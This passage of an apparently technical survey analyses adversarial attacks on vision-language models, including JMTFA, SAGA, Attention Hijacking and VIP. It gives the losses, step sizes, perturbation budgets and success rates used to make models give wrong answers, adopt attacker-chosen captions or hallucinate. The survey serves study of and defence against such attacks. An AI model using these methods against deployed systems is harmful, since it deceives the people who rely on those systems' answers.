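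For these models, Guan and colleagues add the self-attention scores to a product of the cross-attention scores over the layers. This formula can only be shorthand, because each cross-attention matrix has one row per word and one column per patch, and two such matrices can't be multiplied unless the number of words equals the number of patches. Anyone reproducing the attack would have to use the original rules instead.

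### How the attack changes the image and the question

The image part of JMTFA multiplies the relevance scores by the model's image features and computes a loss on the result:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{AFIA}}\big(\hat A_{\text{image}}\odot f(x,q)\big)$$

The Attention Feature Importance Attack (AFIA) aims to weaken the features that support the correct answer. In the formula, $f(x,q)$ are image features that already depend on the question. Guan and colleagues don't define the outer function, so the formula doesn't specify how the loss measures that weakening.

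The researchers compared features from the first layer, a middle layer and the last layer, and used those from the last. They found the middle layers not sensitive enough to decide the output, and features from early layers still describe simple visual detail.

The full attack has five steps:

1. Compute a relevance score for every patch and word from the original image and question.
2. Alter the image with 40 steps of PGD on the loss above, each of size 2/255.
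3. Sort the words of the question by relevance.
4. Have BERT propose up to 48 replacements for each word, and remove antonyms.
5. Replace up to three words, keeping the new question's embedding reasonably close to that of the original (a cosine similarity of at least 0.5).

The word replacement follows BERT-Attack, except that relevance scores rank all the words at once, so the attacker doesn't have to mask them one by one.

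Because the scores stay fixed while PGD runs, the loss does not reward shifts in attention. The scores only determine which features count most in the loss. Attention may still shift as a side effect. In one example, the model's attention moved from a car's doors to other parts of the car. The older attack by Xu and colleagues, which used only an answer loss, also changed the attention maps, so a changed map is not evidence that the relevance scores caused the change.

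Guan and colleagues' algorithm finishes altering the image before it starts on the question, although they describe the two attacks as simultaneous. Its text stage doesn't use the altered image, whereas *CoGA* uses it to help choose which words to change.

### Results on VQAv2

The main test used 5,000 questions from the VQAv2 validation set. Success rates count only questions that the model answered correctly before the attack. The image budget was 8/255, except for VLE, which got 14/255. The last column shows the success rate the joint attack would have if the image and text attacks succeeded independently.

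| Model | Image only | Three words only | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 57.98% | 50.95% | 85.52% | 79.4% |
| VisualBERT | 53.42% | 37.68% | 76.49% | 71.0% |
| LXMERT | 55.50% | 59.45% | 84.14% | 82.0% |
| VLE | 68.06% | 66.49% | 88.27% | 89.3% |

Guan and colleagues attribute the joint attack's success to synergy between the modalities. On the single-stream models, the joint attack beat the independent estimate by five or six points. On the two models with cross-attention, where one would expect the most synergy, the difference was two points for LXMERT and slightly negative for VLE.

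Raising the image perturbation budget from 4/255 to 8/255 increased the image-only success rate by only about two points on ViLT and half a point on VisualBERT.

Some of the reported numbers conflict. The 68.06% image result is attributed to LXMERT in the text but listed under VLE in the table. LXMERT's joint success rate is 84.14% in one table and 80.20% in another, and calculating it from the model's accuracy before and after the attack gives 82.6%. Differences of a few points between these models therefore mean little.

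The breakdown by question type gives the accuracy that remained after the joint attack:

| Model | Yes/no | Number | Colour | Other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 28.30% | 2.10% | 1.30% | 3.40% | 13.10% |
| VisualBERT | 40.10% | 1.30% | 3.50% | 0.70% | 16.64% |
| VLE | 23.00% | 2.51% | 0.00% | 1.80% | 9.70% |
| LXMERT | 3.82% | 5.50% | 1.40% | 8.10% | 12.60% |

At least one LXMERT figure is wrong, because the reported overall accuracy is higher than the accuracy on every type of question, which is impossible. The other three models kept far more accuracy on yes/no questions than on the rest, and Guan and colleagues conclude that yes/no questions are the hardest to attack. Chance probably explains much of the difference, because a guess is far more likely to be right on a yes/no question than on one about colours or numbers.

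All three models scored below 50%, which suggests that the attack reversed some answers rather than only destroying information. However, the attacker also replaced up to three words, and a VQAv2 question has only about six, so some of the new questions must have had different correct answers. The antonym filter would stop "left" from becoming "right", but not "dog" from becoming "cat".

Five students compared 1,000 original questions with their altered versions and scored how well the meaning survived, from 0 to 1. The averages for the four models were between 0.42 and 0.60, and the grammar scores were no better. Scores near the middle of the scale suggest that many replacements changed the meaning, although Guan and colleagues conclude that people could barely tell the questions apart. The automatic similarity measure was also a poor substitute for the students' judgment. The questions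 for LXMERT scored highest on it, at 0.66, but the students gave them the lowest score for meaning. Changes in the questions' meaning don't affect the image-only results, but there is no yes/no breakdown for them.

### True or false statements about position

The second test used 1,000 items from Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR), a dataset in which the model judges whether a statement about an image is true, such as whether a keyboard is to the right of a phone. There are only two possible answers, so every successful attack changes the answer to its opposite. This makes the test closer to yes/no questions than VQAv2 as a whole. VLE was not included because no version trained for the task existed.

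JMTFA did not do very well here. The image attack alone succeeded in 27% to 38% of cases at 8/255, and the joint attack in 53% to 59%. A model guessing at random would also get about half of its previously correct answers wrong. On LXMERT, the joint attack (53.97%) was weaker than changing three words and not the image (59.73%).

Guan and colleagues then added a second term to the image loss, which measures the distance from the correct label, and called this version JMTFA-MSE. The table compares both versions with a combination of PGD and BERT-Attack, the closest attack to JMTFA that does not use relevance scores.

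| Model and task | PGD + BERT-Attack | JMTFA | JMTFA-MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT, VQAv2 | 78.44% | 85.52% | 89.02% |
| VisualBERT, VQAv2 | 73.10% | 76.49% | 70.19% |
| VLE, VQAv2 | 64.43% | 88.27% | 95.50% |
| LXMERT, VQAv2 | 94.34% | 80.20% | 94.48% |
| ViLT, VSR | 31.42% | 59.30% | 91.90% |
| VisualBERT, VSR | 34.86% | 53.00% | 90.40% |
| LXMERT, VSR | 50.36% | 53.97% | 91.20% |

On VSR, the label term raised the success rate to about 90%, far above chance. Weakening the relevant features mostly makes the answer uncertain, and flipping it reliably requires a loss tied to the label. The label term alone might have worked just as well, but the comparison doesn't include an attack that uses it without relevance scores.

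JMTFA beat PGD with BERT-Attack in six of the seven comparisons. It did 14 points worse on LXMERT with VQAv2, although Guan and colleagues say that it surpassed the baselines. The baselines may also have been weak. On VLE, single-step FGSM succeeded more often (69.03%) than multi-step PGD (64.43%) when both were combined with BERT-Attack, which rarely happens when PGD works properly. The baselines ran with default settings, so they may not have had the larger budget that JMTFA used on VLE.

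The spatial results also vary widely between relations. Under attack, VisualBERT got all 63 statements with "in" wrong but got about 65% of the 92 statements with "under" right. ViLT got about half right for both relations. Guan and colleagues mention a bias toward "true" in this task and toward "yes" in VQA. If the attack pushes a model toward one answer, its accuracy on each relation depends partly on how many of that relation's statements are true.

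### Pixels or detected objects

ViLT and VLE process pixels directly. VisualBERT and LXMERT instead receive a list of numbers for each object that a detector, Faster R-CNN, finds in the image. To attack these two models by altering the photograph, the attacker would have to compute the gradient back through the detector. Changing the list of numbers directly is easier, but there may be no photograph that produces the changed list.

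Guan and colleagues give image sizes and pixel budgets but do not explain how the gradient passes through the object detector. They contrast the "pixel-level" perturbations from ViLT and VLE with "object level" ones, which suggests that the attacks on VisualBERT and LXMERT changed the object features, not the pixels. If so, the budget of 8/255 does not measure how visible the change is. The LXMERT results would then be poor evidence that an altered photograph could fool a cross-attention model, and VLE would be the only cross-attention model in the study with a clear pixel attack.

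A transfer test offers somewhat better evidence. Image-question pairs made on ViLT succeeded on VisualBERT 80.76% of the time, and pairs made on VLE succeeded on LXMERT 82.62% of the time. The image perturbations started from pixels, but the pairs also contained altered questions, and there is no separate figure for the images. Pairs made on ViLT succeeded on VisualBERT more often than pairs made on VisualBERT itself (76.49%), which is odd because attacks normally weaken when moved to another model. This may be because the changed words caused most of the wrong answers.

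### Whether text matters more, and whether size protects

Guan and colleagues conclude that dual-stream models seem to rely more on text than single-stream models do. Replacing three words succeeded more often on the dual-stream models LXMERT and VLE (59% and 66%) than on the single-stream models ViLT and VisualBERT (51% and 38%). But the two pairs also differ in their training and encoders, so the number of streams may not be the cause.

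The text attack and the image attack are harder to compare, because changes to words and changes to pixel values have no common unit. The image attack was stronger on all four models when the text attack changed one word. When the text attack changed three words, it was stronger than the image attack on LXMERT. On VLE, the three-word attack beat the image attack at a pixel budget of 8/255 but not at 14/255. Which attack is stronger therefore depends on the budgets the attacker chooses.

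The task may matter more than the design. In *CoGA*, the model ALBEF was more vulnerable to changed words than to changed pixels on VQAv2. But when it had to match images with captions from Flickr30K, changing words succeeded 5.58% of the time on average, compared with 53.53% for changing pixels.

The JMTFA experiments only weakly support the claim that size does not predict robustness. The four models also differed in design and training, and one was attacked with a larger budget, so the effect of size can't be isolated. Kwak and colleagues made a more useful comparison within one model family, trying five attacks on two sizes of Qwen3-VL. Two attacks rarely worked on either size (1% and 7%). The other three all succeeded more often on the version with 235 billion parameters (57% to 63%) than on the one with 30 billion (52% to 57%). These attacks aimed to change a caption, and two sizes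 are too few to show a trend, but the results give no reason to expect a larger model to be safer.

### Attend and Attack

Attention-guided attacks are older than these models. In 2018, Sharma, Kalra and colleagues, in *Attend and Attack*, attacked Show, Ask, Attend and Answer, a VQA model that predates the Transformer designs. The model combines features of the question and the image, spreads attention over a 14 by 14 grid of image locations, and answers from the weighted features.

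Most attacks optimise each image separately. Sharma and colleagues instead trained a second network to produce the noise. It receives the image features after the VQA model has weighted them by attention, and four layers then expand them into a perturbation of 448 by 448 pixels. The training loss is

$$\|N\|-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$$

where $N$ is the noise and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the loss on the correct answer. The first term keeps the noise small and the second makes the answer wrong. Attention enters only through the features that the network receives.

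| Attack | Yes/no accuracy | Colour | Number | Other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 62.3% | 31.7% | 41.2% | 61.1% |
| FGSM (one gradient step) | 65.0% | 45.4% | 30.0% | 35.0% | 47.9% |
| Iterative FGSM | 60.0% | 34.4% | 24.3% | 26.4% | 40.8% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 60.7% | 35.5% | 25.0% | 27.1% | 41.6% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 65.1% | 38.2% | 31.5% | 39.6% | 48.9% |
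| Attend and Attack | 37.0% | 12.8% | 30.9% | 36.6% | 33.4% |

Attend and Attack brought accuracy on yes/no questions well below 50%, which suggests that it turned many correct answers into their opposites. The four gradient attacks barely reduced accuracy on these questions. On number questions and the "other" category, the iterative gradient attacks reduced accuracy more than Attend and Attack did.

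It is doubtful that attention explains the difference, because Sharma and colleagues did not test the same noise-producing network with unweighted features. The gradient attacks also look far weaker than they should. FGSM and its two iterative versions reportedly added average noise of about 0.68, measured as a squared difference, and Carlini and Wagner's attack added almost 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changes that large would wreck the picture, yet FGSM lowered yes/no accuracy by less than two points. On the same scale, the 0.0048 for Attend and Attack corresponds to a typical change of about 18 steps out of 255, which is much smaller but probably still visible.

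Sharma and colleagues observed that attacks distorting the attention map usually also changed the answer. Either could have caused the other, or the damaged image features could have caused both.

### The Transferable MultiModal attack

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) introduced the Transferable MultiModal (TMM) attack in *Transferable Multimodal Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, designing it to work on models that the attacker can't inspect. The attack uses the cross-attention map to set how much of the perturbation budget each part of the image gets. The attacker prepares the image and text on ALBEF, which has cross-attention, and then submits them to other models.

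The attacker uses cross-attention scores to find the image regions and words that matter most to the decision, then gives those regions a larger share of the perturbation budget and replaces those words. Different models are assumed to rely on the same features, such as an object's colour and its name, so damaging these features should also work on other models. *Transferable Multimodal Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* uses one loss to blur the structure of the important regions and another to act on the combined image and text features, but neither is designed to shift attention.

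The attack improved on earlier ones by an average of 20.47% across models including BLIP, METER and ViLT. The tasks were matching images with captions, finding the object a phrase describes, and deciding whether a sentence follows from an image (visual entailment). Visual entailment is fairly similar to answering a yes/no question, but the evaluation did not include VQA.

Concentrating on attended regions may also make an attack transfer less well to other models. *MAA* (2025) argues that such attacks overfit to the model that supplied the attention map, because another model may rely on other parts of the image. MAA therefore looks for weaknesses in the image that depend less on any one model.

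### The Stage-wise Attention-Guided Attack

In the newest of these attacks, the Stage-wise Attention-Guided Attack (SAGA), Kwak and colleagues test whether one model's attention map is useful against many others. SAGA uses an attention map from Qwen3-VL-8B, a joint self-attention model, and gradients from three CLIP models, and it needs no access to the target model. Its goal is to make the target describe an image with a different image's caption.

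To test whether attention is a useful guide, the researchers paired 10 images with 5 target captions and altered 20 random regions for each pair, one at a time. The attention a region received was positively correlated with the effect of altering it on the loss in most layers of Qwen3-VL-8B and two LLaVA models. The correlation was strongest in the 17th layer of the smaller LLaVA, the 6th of the larger one and the 29th of Qwen3-VL-8B. The 1,000 measurements come from only ten images, so they show less about images in general than their number suggests. The choice of layer also affected the attack, which did five points worse on each of two targets when it used the attention map from a layer with a low correlation.

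A second experiment measured how attention shifted as the attack changed the hotspot, the most attended tenth of the image. Average attention fell by half in the hotspot, rose by 43% in the second most attended tenth, and rose by about 27% in the rest of the image. If the logits of patches outside the hotspot had stayed the same, average attention would have risen by about 32% in both of the other regions. The attack evidently changed those logits too, as Kwak and colleagues acknowledge. They use the larger rise as a reason to attack the second most attended tenth next. However, about three quarters of the attention gained outside the hotspot went to the least attended 80% of the image, because it contains many more patches.

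SAGA uses attention to choose patches on a fixed schedule. It prompts Qwen3-VL-8B to describe the image and averages the attention from the description's words to each patch. The attack then runs in ten stages. The first is limited to the most attended 10% of patches, the second to the most attended 20%, and so on up to the whole image. Each stage selects three regions with high attention and limited overlap, for a total of 30.

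Each region gets 10 of the 300 gradient steps. In each step, the attacker takes a random crop of the region and makes its CLIP embedding more similar to that of the target caption. The loss includes only this similarity, so attention only determines where the image is changed. Each step changes a pixel by at most 1/255, so a pixel that belongs to only one region can change by at most 10/255, although the limit is 16/255.

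M-Attack and FOA-Attack, the two strongest competing attacks, use the same CLIP models but crop at random from the whole image. The table gives the share of 1,000 images for which a language model judged the target's description similar enough to the planned caption.

| Target | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36% | 35% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 25% | 35% |
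| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31% | 35% | 43% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 44% | 45% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35% | 36% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9% | 8% | 12% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62% | 65% | 67% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 17% | 18% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41% | 42% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 40% | 43% | 56% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 52% | 53% | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 57% | 62% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 42% | 42% | 47% |

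SAGA did best on all fourteen models. The success rate depends heavily on the judge. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it falls from 49% to 26% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the judge. SAGA still came first with each of the two other judges tested. It also changed the pixels less than M-Attack did, with an LPIPS of 0.197 compared with 0.228. But at a budget of 16/255, people comparing images side by side tend to notice the difference.

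Attention accounts for only part of the advantage. Kwak and colleagues repeated the attack with the same schedule but with regions chosen at random, and again with the regions that received the least attention:

| Target | Most attended regions | Random regions | Least attended regions | Best rival attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 47.2% | 46.2% | 36% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 47% | 45% | 43% | 42% |

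On Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacking even the least attended regions gave a success rate ten points above that of the best competing method, so most of the improvement must come from working through the image region by region. Choosing regions by attention added about two points over choosing them at random, and with 1,000 images, each figure has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. On Qwen3.8 27B, the overall improvement was smaller, but attention accounted for a larger share of it.

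The order of the regions had more effect. Reversing the order of the same 30 regions lowered the average success rate on four models from 49% to 40%. A random order gave 41%, and switching to the next region after every step gave 43%. Nearly all of the effect came from three of the models, because the reverse order did equally well on Gemini 2.5 Flash. SAGA goes from the most attended regions to less attended ones, but also from small regions to large ones, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two matters.

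Recomputing SAGA's attention map at every stage of the attack raised the average success rate across nine models only from 47% to 48% and took four times as long. The map also didn't have to come from the target model. Attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B succeeded 69% of the time with its own map, 71% with the larger LLaVA's map and 67% with Qwen3-VL-8B's. These results count against the concern in *MAA* about overfitting to one model's attention, but SAGA is only a mild test of it because its gradients come from different models than its map.

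Kwak and colleagues also asked four models 100 questions from VQAv2 about the altered images. Average accuracy fell from 71.34% on the original images to 44.25% with SAGA, 46.92% with M-Attack and 47.25% with FOA-Attack. With so few questions, the differences between the three attacks are too small to be meaningful. The attacks altered the images to produce a false caption, without regard to the questions. The scores also combine yes/no questions with other types, so they don't show how many answers flipped from "yes" to "no".

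## Attacks that move attention between image and question

JMTFA and SAGA use an attention map to decide where to change an image, but their losses don't reward any change in the attention itself. Other attacks put the attention weights into the loss, so the gradient changes the pixels to push attention toward the pattern the attacker wants. Three of the four attacks below act on joint self-attention in the language model, one acts on self-attention in the image encoder, and none has a loss on a cross-attention layer.

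### What happens to attention when the question changes

An attacker who posts a photograph online doesn't know what people will ask a model about it. An image altered to make the model answer "Is there a dog?" wrongly may not affect its answer to "What colour is the car?". In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted a single altered image to produce the same response to any question. They had white-box access to their target models, which all use joint self-attention.

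They first ran PGD on InternVL-2.5 with an ordinary answer loss and tracked the attention weights. As the attack progressed, a few heads in the middle layers gave more attention to the image and less to the question, while most heads still attended mainly to the text. They then paired the altered image with new questions. Those few heads still showed this shift when the model wrote the target response, but not when it answered normally.

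This doesn't establish that attention to the image made the attack transfer. The attention weights are computed for the words of the response, and a successful attack produces different words from a failed one, so the attention may differ only because the responses differ.

Moving attention from the question to the image could plausibly make a response depend less on the question. In a causal model that receives the image before the question, the image tokens can't attend to the question, so their keys and values are the same whatever the user asks. Wang and colleagues derive a bound on the question's influence by assuming that a new question affects the response only through direct attention. Under that assumption, changing the question changes the target token's lead over its closest rival by at most a constant times the total attention on the question. However, the question can also affect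 the response through other tokens that have already absorbed information from it.

### The attention ratio and its penalty

Attention Hijacking adds a loss that pushes the response to attend to the image. For response token $y$ in one head, let $a_{y,x}$ be the attention weight that $y$ gives to input token $x$. With $I$ as the set of image tokens and $Q$ as the set of question tokens, the image-to-text attention ratio is

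$$\rho_y=\frac{\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{x\in I}a_{y,x}}{\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q}a_{y,x}+\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The appendix of the paper defines the weight with the two tokens' roles reversed, so that the input token supplies the query. In a causal model that weight would always be zero, so the loss makes sense only with the response token as the query.

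The penalty for one head and one response token is

$$\max(0,\;r-\rho_y)^2$$

with the threshold $r$ set to 1.5. This is a hinge penalty, meaning that it disappears once the ratio reaches the threshold. The attack adds up the penalties over all the tokens of the target response and over 40% of the heads in every layer. It picks the heads at random at the start, uses the same head numbers in each layer, and keeps them throughout.

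Suppose a model has 576 image tokens, as LLaVA-1.5 does, and the question has 12. The table shows invented attention weights for one head as the attack changes the image. The rest of the head's attention goes to other tokens, such as earlier words of the response.

| Stage | Total weight on image | Average per image token | Total weight on question | Average per question token | Ratio | Penalty |
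|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.576 | 0.0010 | 0.0240 | 0.0020 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Midway | 0.691 | 0.0012 | 0.0120 | 0.0010 | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| End | 0.691 | 0.0012 | 0.0096 | 0.0008 | 1.5 | 0.00 |

The ratio compares average attention per token, not the total. At the start, the image receives 24 times as much total attention as the question, but the average image token receives only half as much as the average question token. Between the last two stages, the ratio rises only because the question loses attention.

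The penalty depends on attention weights rather than logits, so its gradient can be weak. If the logits of all the image tokens rise slightly and equally relative to those of the question, the penalty falls at a rate of $2(r-\rho)\rho$, which is 1.0 at a ratio of 0.5 but only 0.03 at a ratio of 0.01. Heads that give the image very little attention are therefore the hardest to redirect.

### The combined loss and the step size

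The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}}$$

The first term is the usual teacher-forced loss on the target response, and $\lambda$ is 1. The attacker also optimises the image jointly for the original question and two paraphrases.

Each update uses momentum. The attack runs for 300 steps, with a step size that starts at 1/255 (2/255 for Qwen2.5-VL) and shrinks tenfold every 100 steps. With a fixed step size, the loss began to oscillate after 100 to 200 steps, and the attack alternated between success and failure. The last 100 steps can change a pixel value by at most one brightness level in total (two for Qwen2.5-VL), so rounding colour values to whole numbers when saving the image could undo some of this refinement.

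### Results across questions

The main test used 100 images from VLGuard, a safety dataset, with harmless questions and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The five target responses ranged from "None." to a 17-word sentence. For each image, Wang and colleagues tried the original question, five paraphrases, and five irrelevant questions written for other images. The other attacks in the table use only an answer loss. VMA, the Vision-language model Manipulation Attack, almost always produced false "no" answers in the earlier POPE test.

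| Model | Question | PGD | PGD with momentum | VMA | Attention Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Original | 69.2% | 68.0% | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| | Similar | 52.0% | 46.4% | 51.2% | 86.0% |
| | Irrelevant | 23.8% | 15.8% | 8.6% | 67.4% |
| InternVL-2.5 | Original | 92.8% | 96.4% | 94.4% | 97.8% |
| | Similar | 34.1% | 19.8% | 3.5% | 97.1% |
| | Irrelevant | 3.5% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 95.7% |
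| Qwen2.5-VL | Original | 26.8% | 21.6% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| | Similar | 12.2% | 9.3% | 15.0% | 79.0% |
| | Irrelevant | 1.6% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL | Original | 96.4% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| | Similar | 83.1% | 74.8% | 19.2% | 89.0% |
| | Irrelevant | 29.6% | 18.6% | 0.1% | 64.5% |

On the original question, Attention Hijacking had almost no advantage over the best of the other attacks, so an attacker who knows the question gains little by using it. On irrelevant questions, it succeeded 95.7% of the time on InternVL-2.5, compared with 3.5% for PGD. The pattern was the same on 100 images from VQAv2, where its success rate on irrelevant questions ranged from 59.0% to 87.0% across the four models and no other attack exceeded 25.0%.

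The scoring somewhat exaggerates the gap because a response counts as a success only if it matches the target exactly. In one example, the target was "Sorry, I cannot assist with it." and the momentum attack made the model reply "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." to three paraphrases, so all three count as failures. In the examples with irrelevant questions, however, the other attacks produce ordinary answers, so the strict scoring can't explain most of the difference there.

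In a test on InternVL-2.5 with one target response, smaller and less noticeable perturbations had a success rate on irrelevant questions of 92.8% at a budget of 8/255 and 73.6% at 4/255.

### How much the attention loss contributes

Attention Hijacking differs from the other attacks in its attention loss, its optimiser and its extra questions. Wang and colleagues removed these parts one at a time on InternVL-2.5, using the refusal "Sorry, I cannot assist with it" as the target. They also gave PGD the same extra questions and tried three other attention losses.

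| Attack | Original | Similar | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Hijacking | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Without extra questions | 100% | 99.3% | 96.0% |
| With a fixed step size | 90.0% | 86.7% | 74.7% |
| Without the attention loss | 100% | 90.7% | 14.0% |
| PGD with extra questions | 85.0% | 30.4% | 12.2% |
| Ratio loss with no threshold | 97.0% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| Absolute-margin loss | 100% | 95.3% | 73.0% |
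| Loss that matches an image-only pattern | 100% | 70.6% | 20.0% |

Removing the attention loss reduces the attack's success rate on irrelevant questions from 99.6% to 14.0%. On paraphrases, the attack still succeeds 90.7% of the time without that loss, so most of its advantage over PGD there must come from the better optimiser.

The attack succeeded on 88.8% of irrelevant questions even with the attention loss weighted at just $\lambda = 0.01$, but on only 23.4% at $\lambda = 0.001$. Setting the attention threshold well above 1.5 made the answer loss harder to reduce. Applying the attention loss to a single early or middle layer generally worked better than applying it to a single late layer.

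Drawing attention to the image does not reliably make an attack transfer better. The image-only loss pulls all attention toward the image and spreads it evenly across the image, but it barely helped on irrelevant questions and did worse on paraphrases than using no attention loss. Spreading attention evenly may work poorly because the attacker needs the response to draw on the patches that carry the attack.

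The comparison was unfair to the absolute-margin loss because its penalty could never reach zero. The loss requires the average weight on an image token to exceed the average weight on a text token by 0.02. With more than 50 image tokens, the total weight would have to exceed one, which is impossible.

### What counts as success on POPE

Wang and colleagues tested yes/no questions using 100 POPE images with six questions each. They optimised each image to produce the response "No, there is nothing in the image" to one question, then tested whether it produced the same response to the other five. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, every attack succeeded at least 98% of the time on the original question. On the other five, Attention Hijacking succeeded 95.6% of the time, compared with 39.6% for PGD, 36.4% for PGD with momentum and 26.8% for VMA.

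An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o-mini, given the image, question and response, classified the response as wrong, so a success was not necessarily a change from "yes" to "no". POPE has six questions per image, and the correct answer to three of them is "no", so "yes" can be correct for at most three of the five test questions, or 60%. If the sample kept POPE's usual balance, at least 35.6 percentage points of the 95.6% success rate came from questions whose correct answer was "no".

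The judge probably marked those responses wrong because their second half, "There is nothing in the image," is false of any ordinary photograph, even when the "No" before it is right. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers treated such questions. The judge also marked 22% of responses to unaltered images as wrong, so some of the successes come from the model's ordinary mistakes or the judge's own.

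The test does show that one altered image can make the model answer "no" to any question about whether something is in it. With a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the model would wrongly answer "no" to "Is there a dog?" but correctly answer "no" to "Is there a cat?" An image that always produces the same answer can't make the model wrong on both questions.

### Changing the question's embedding instead

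The same method can make the response attend to the text instead of the image. The attacker leaves the image unchanged, adds learned vectors to the end of the question, and inverts the ratio. The attacker wants one set of vectors to work with many images.

On VQAv2, this version succeeded 100% of the time with the original image, 99.0% with similar images and 98.0% with unrelated ones. Plain PGD already reached 100%, 94.2% and 91.0%, which left little room for the attention loss to improve the results. An attacker who can only type a question couldn't use these vectors.

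### Drawing attention to a word in the response

Attention can also move to a token that belongs to neither the image nor the question. An attention sink is a token that receives a very large share of the attention from the tokens after it. *Mirage in the Eyes* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such tokens to make models describe things that aren't in the picture. The attack acts on joint self-attention in the language model.

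Sinks usually carry little meaning of their own. In LLaVA-1.5's responses, up to 73.5% of them were tokens such as punctuation marks and articles. Sentences after a sink also matched the image less well than those before it. Wang and colleagues trace this to training data in which responses first describe the image and then drift into summaries and speculation. But later sentences tend to match the image less well anyway, so the sink may only mark where the drift begins.

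The attack repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a response to the current image.
2. The attacker finds the response token whose internal state is most similar to the average state of the image and prompt tokens. This is the candidate sink, $s$.
3. The attacker computes a loss that rewards later tokens for attending to $s$, and a second loss that makes the internal state of $s$ more similar to that average, up to a limit.
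4. The attacker takes a signed gradient step on the pixels and returns to the budget.

If the attention weights serve as probabilities in the cross-entropy, the attention loss is the sum of $-\log a_{i,s}$ over the later tokens $i$. Each term's derivative with respect to its logit is $a_{i,s}-1$, which is close to −1 when the weight is tiny. A loss on the weight itself would have a weak gradient there because the softmax saturates, and the logarithm avoids this problem.

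The attack's loss contains no target answer. Its effects were small. At budgets of up to 8/255, it raised the share of caption sentences that GPT-4 judged to contain hallucinations by at most 4.9 to 6.5 points, depending on which of the four open models was tested. Random noise raised the share by 5.2 points on MiniGPT-4, almost as much as the attack's best result of 6.5, but had less effect on the other three models.

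On OK-VQA, the attack at 8/255 lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 60.00% to 52.33% and Shikra's from 55.33% to 53.33%. An attack using the ordinary answer loss lowered accuracy far more on the same dataset at only 1/255, but it was tested on a different model, OpenFlamingo.

This method is poorly suited to yes/no questions. The model usually gives its answer in the first token, but the attention loss applies only to tokens that come after a sink in the response. If the whole reply is "Yes", there are no later tokens to redirect. In a long answer, the attack would be more likely to add false details than to change the first word.

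### Hiding an object from the image encoder

Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *VIP*, tried to protect privacy by hiding part of a photograph from vision-language models. They tested this by asking the models "Is there any [label] in the image?" about an object that was present, so a successful attack would change the answer from "yes" to "no".

Their attack acts on self-attention in the image encoder, before the model combines the image with the question. The attacker marks a region $R$, such as a box around the dog, and minimises

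$$\sum_{l=1}^{L_{\max}}\sum_h\Big(\sum_i\sum_{j\in R}a^{(l,h)}_{ij}+\lambda_v\sum_{j\in R}\|v^{(l,h)}_j\|\Big)$$

The first term is the attention that all the encoder's tokens give to patches in the region, and the second is the size of those patches' value vectors. If both are small, little information about the dog should spread to other patches through the encoder.

The test used 1,000 ImageNet images in which each model detected the marked object before the attack. The table gives the share of images in which the model still detected the object afterwards. The rival attack, Patch Representation Misalignment, disrupts the region's features without targeting attention. None of these versions limits how much a pixel can change.

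| Model | Attention loss only | Value loss only | Both | Rival attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.0% | 58.3% | 1.7% | 13.46% |
| InstructBLIP | 28.6% | 10.6% | 10.5% | 17.5% |
| BLIP-2 | 14.1% | 10.65% | 6.1% | 14.3% |

These results show that an attention loss with no answer term can change most "yes" answers. On LLaVA-1.5, it did far better than a loss on the values, but on InstructBLIP, adding it to the value loss made no real difference. The results aren't directly comparable across models, because the attack covered only the first encoder layer in LLaVA-1.5 and the first 24 layers in the other two.

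Brachemi Meftah and colleagues suggest that the value term has the stronger gradient, probably because of the softmax. This would agree with the earlier measurements on image classifiers and explain why changing $\lambda_v$ from 0.1 to 5 had almost no effect, since even a small weight may be enough for the value term to dominate.

The attack eventually fails as deeper encoder layers are added to the loss. With all layers up to the 32nd included, BLIP-2 still detected 65.4% of the objects and InstructBLIP 79.1%. In BLIP-2's encoder, tokens attend mainly to themselves and their neighbours until about the 24th layer. After that, a token no longer corresponds closely to its original patch, so suppressing the tokens at the dog's position doesn't necessarily suppress the dog.

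The changes are often visible, especially in flat areas of the picture. When pixel changes were limited to 20/255, still more than most of the attacks above allow, BLIP-2 detected 30.8% of the objects and InstructBLIP 39.6%. There are no results for LLaVA-1.5 with a pixel limit.

As in the earlier VMA test, every correct answer was "yes", so the attack might have made the models answer "no" to every question. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues checked for this by comparing captions before and after the attack. On LLaVA-1.5, the average similarity was 0.510 on a scale where identical captions score 1, compared with 0.338 for the rival attack. The captions evidently kept some of their content, but the marked regions covered about 62% of each image on average, so there was often little outside them to describe. Yes/no questions about objects outside the marked regions would have tested this more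 clearly.

### Spreading an attack from one image to another

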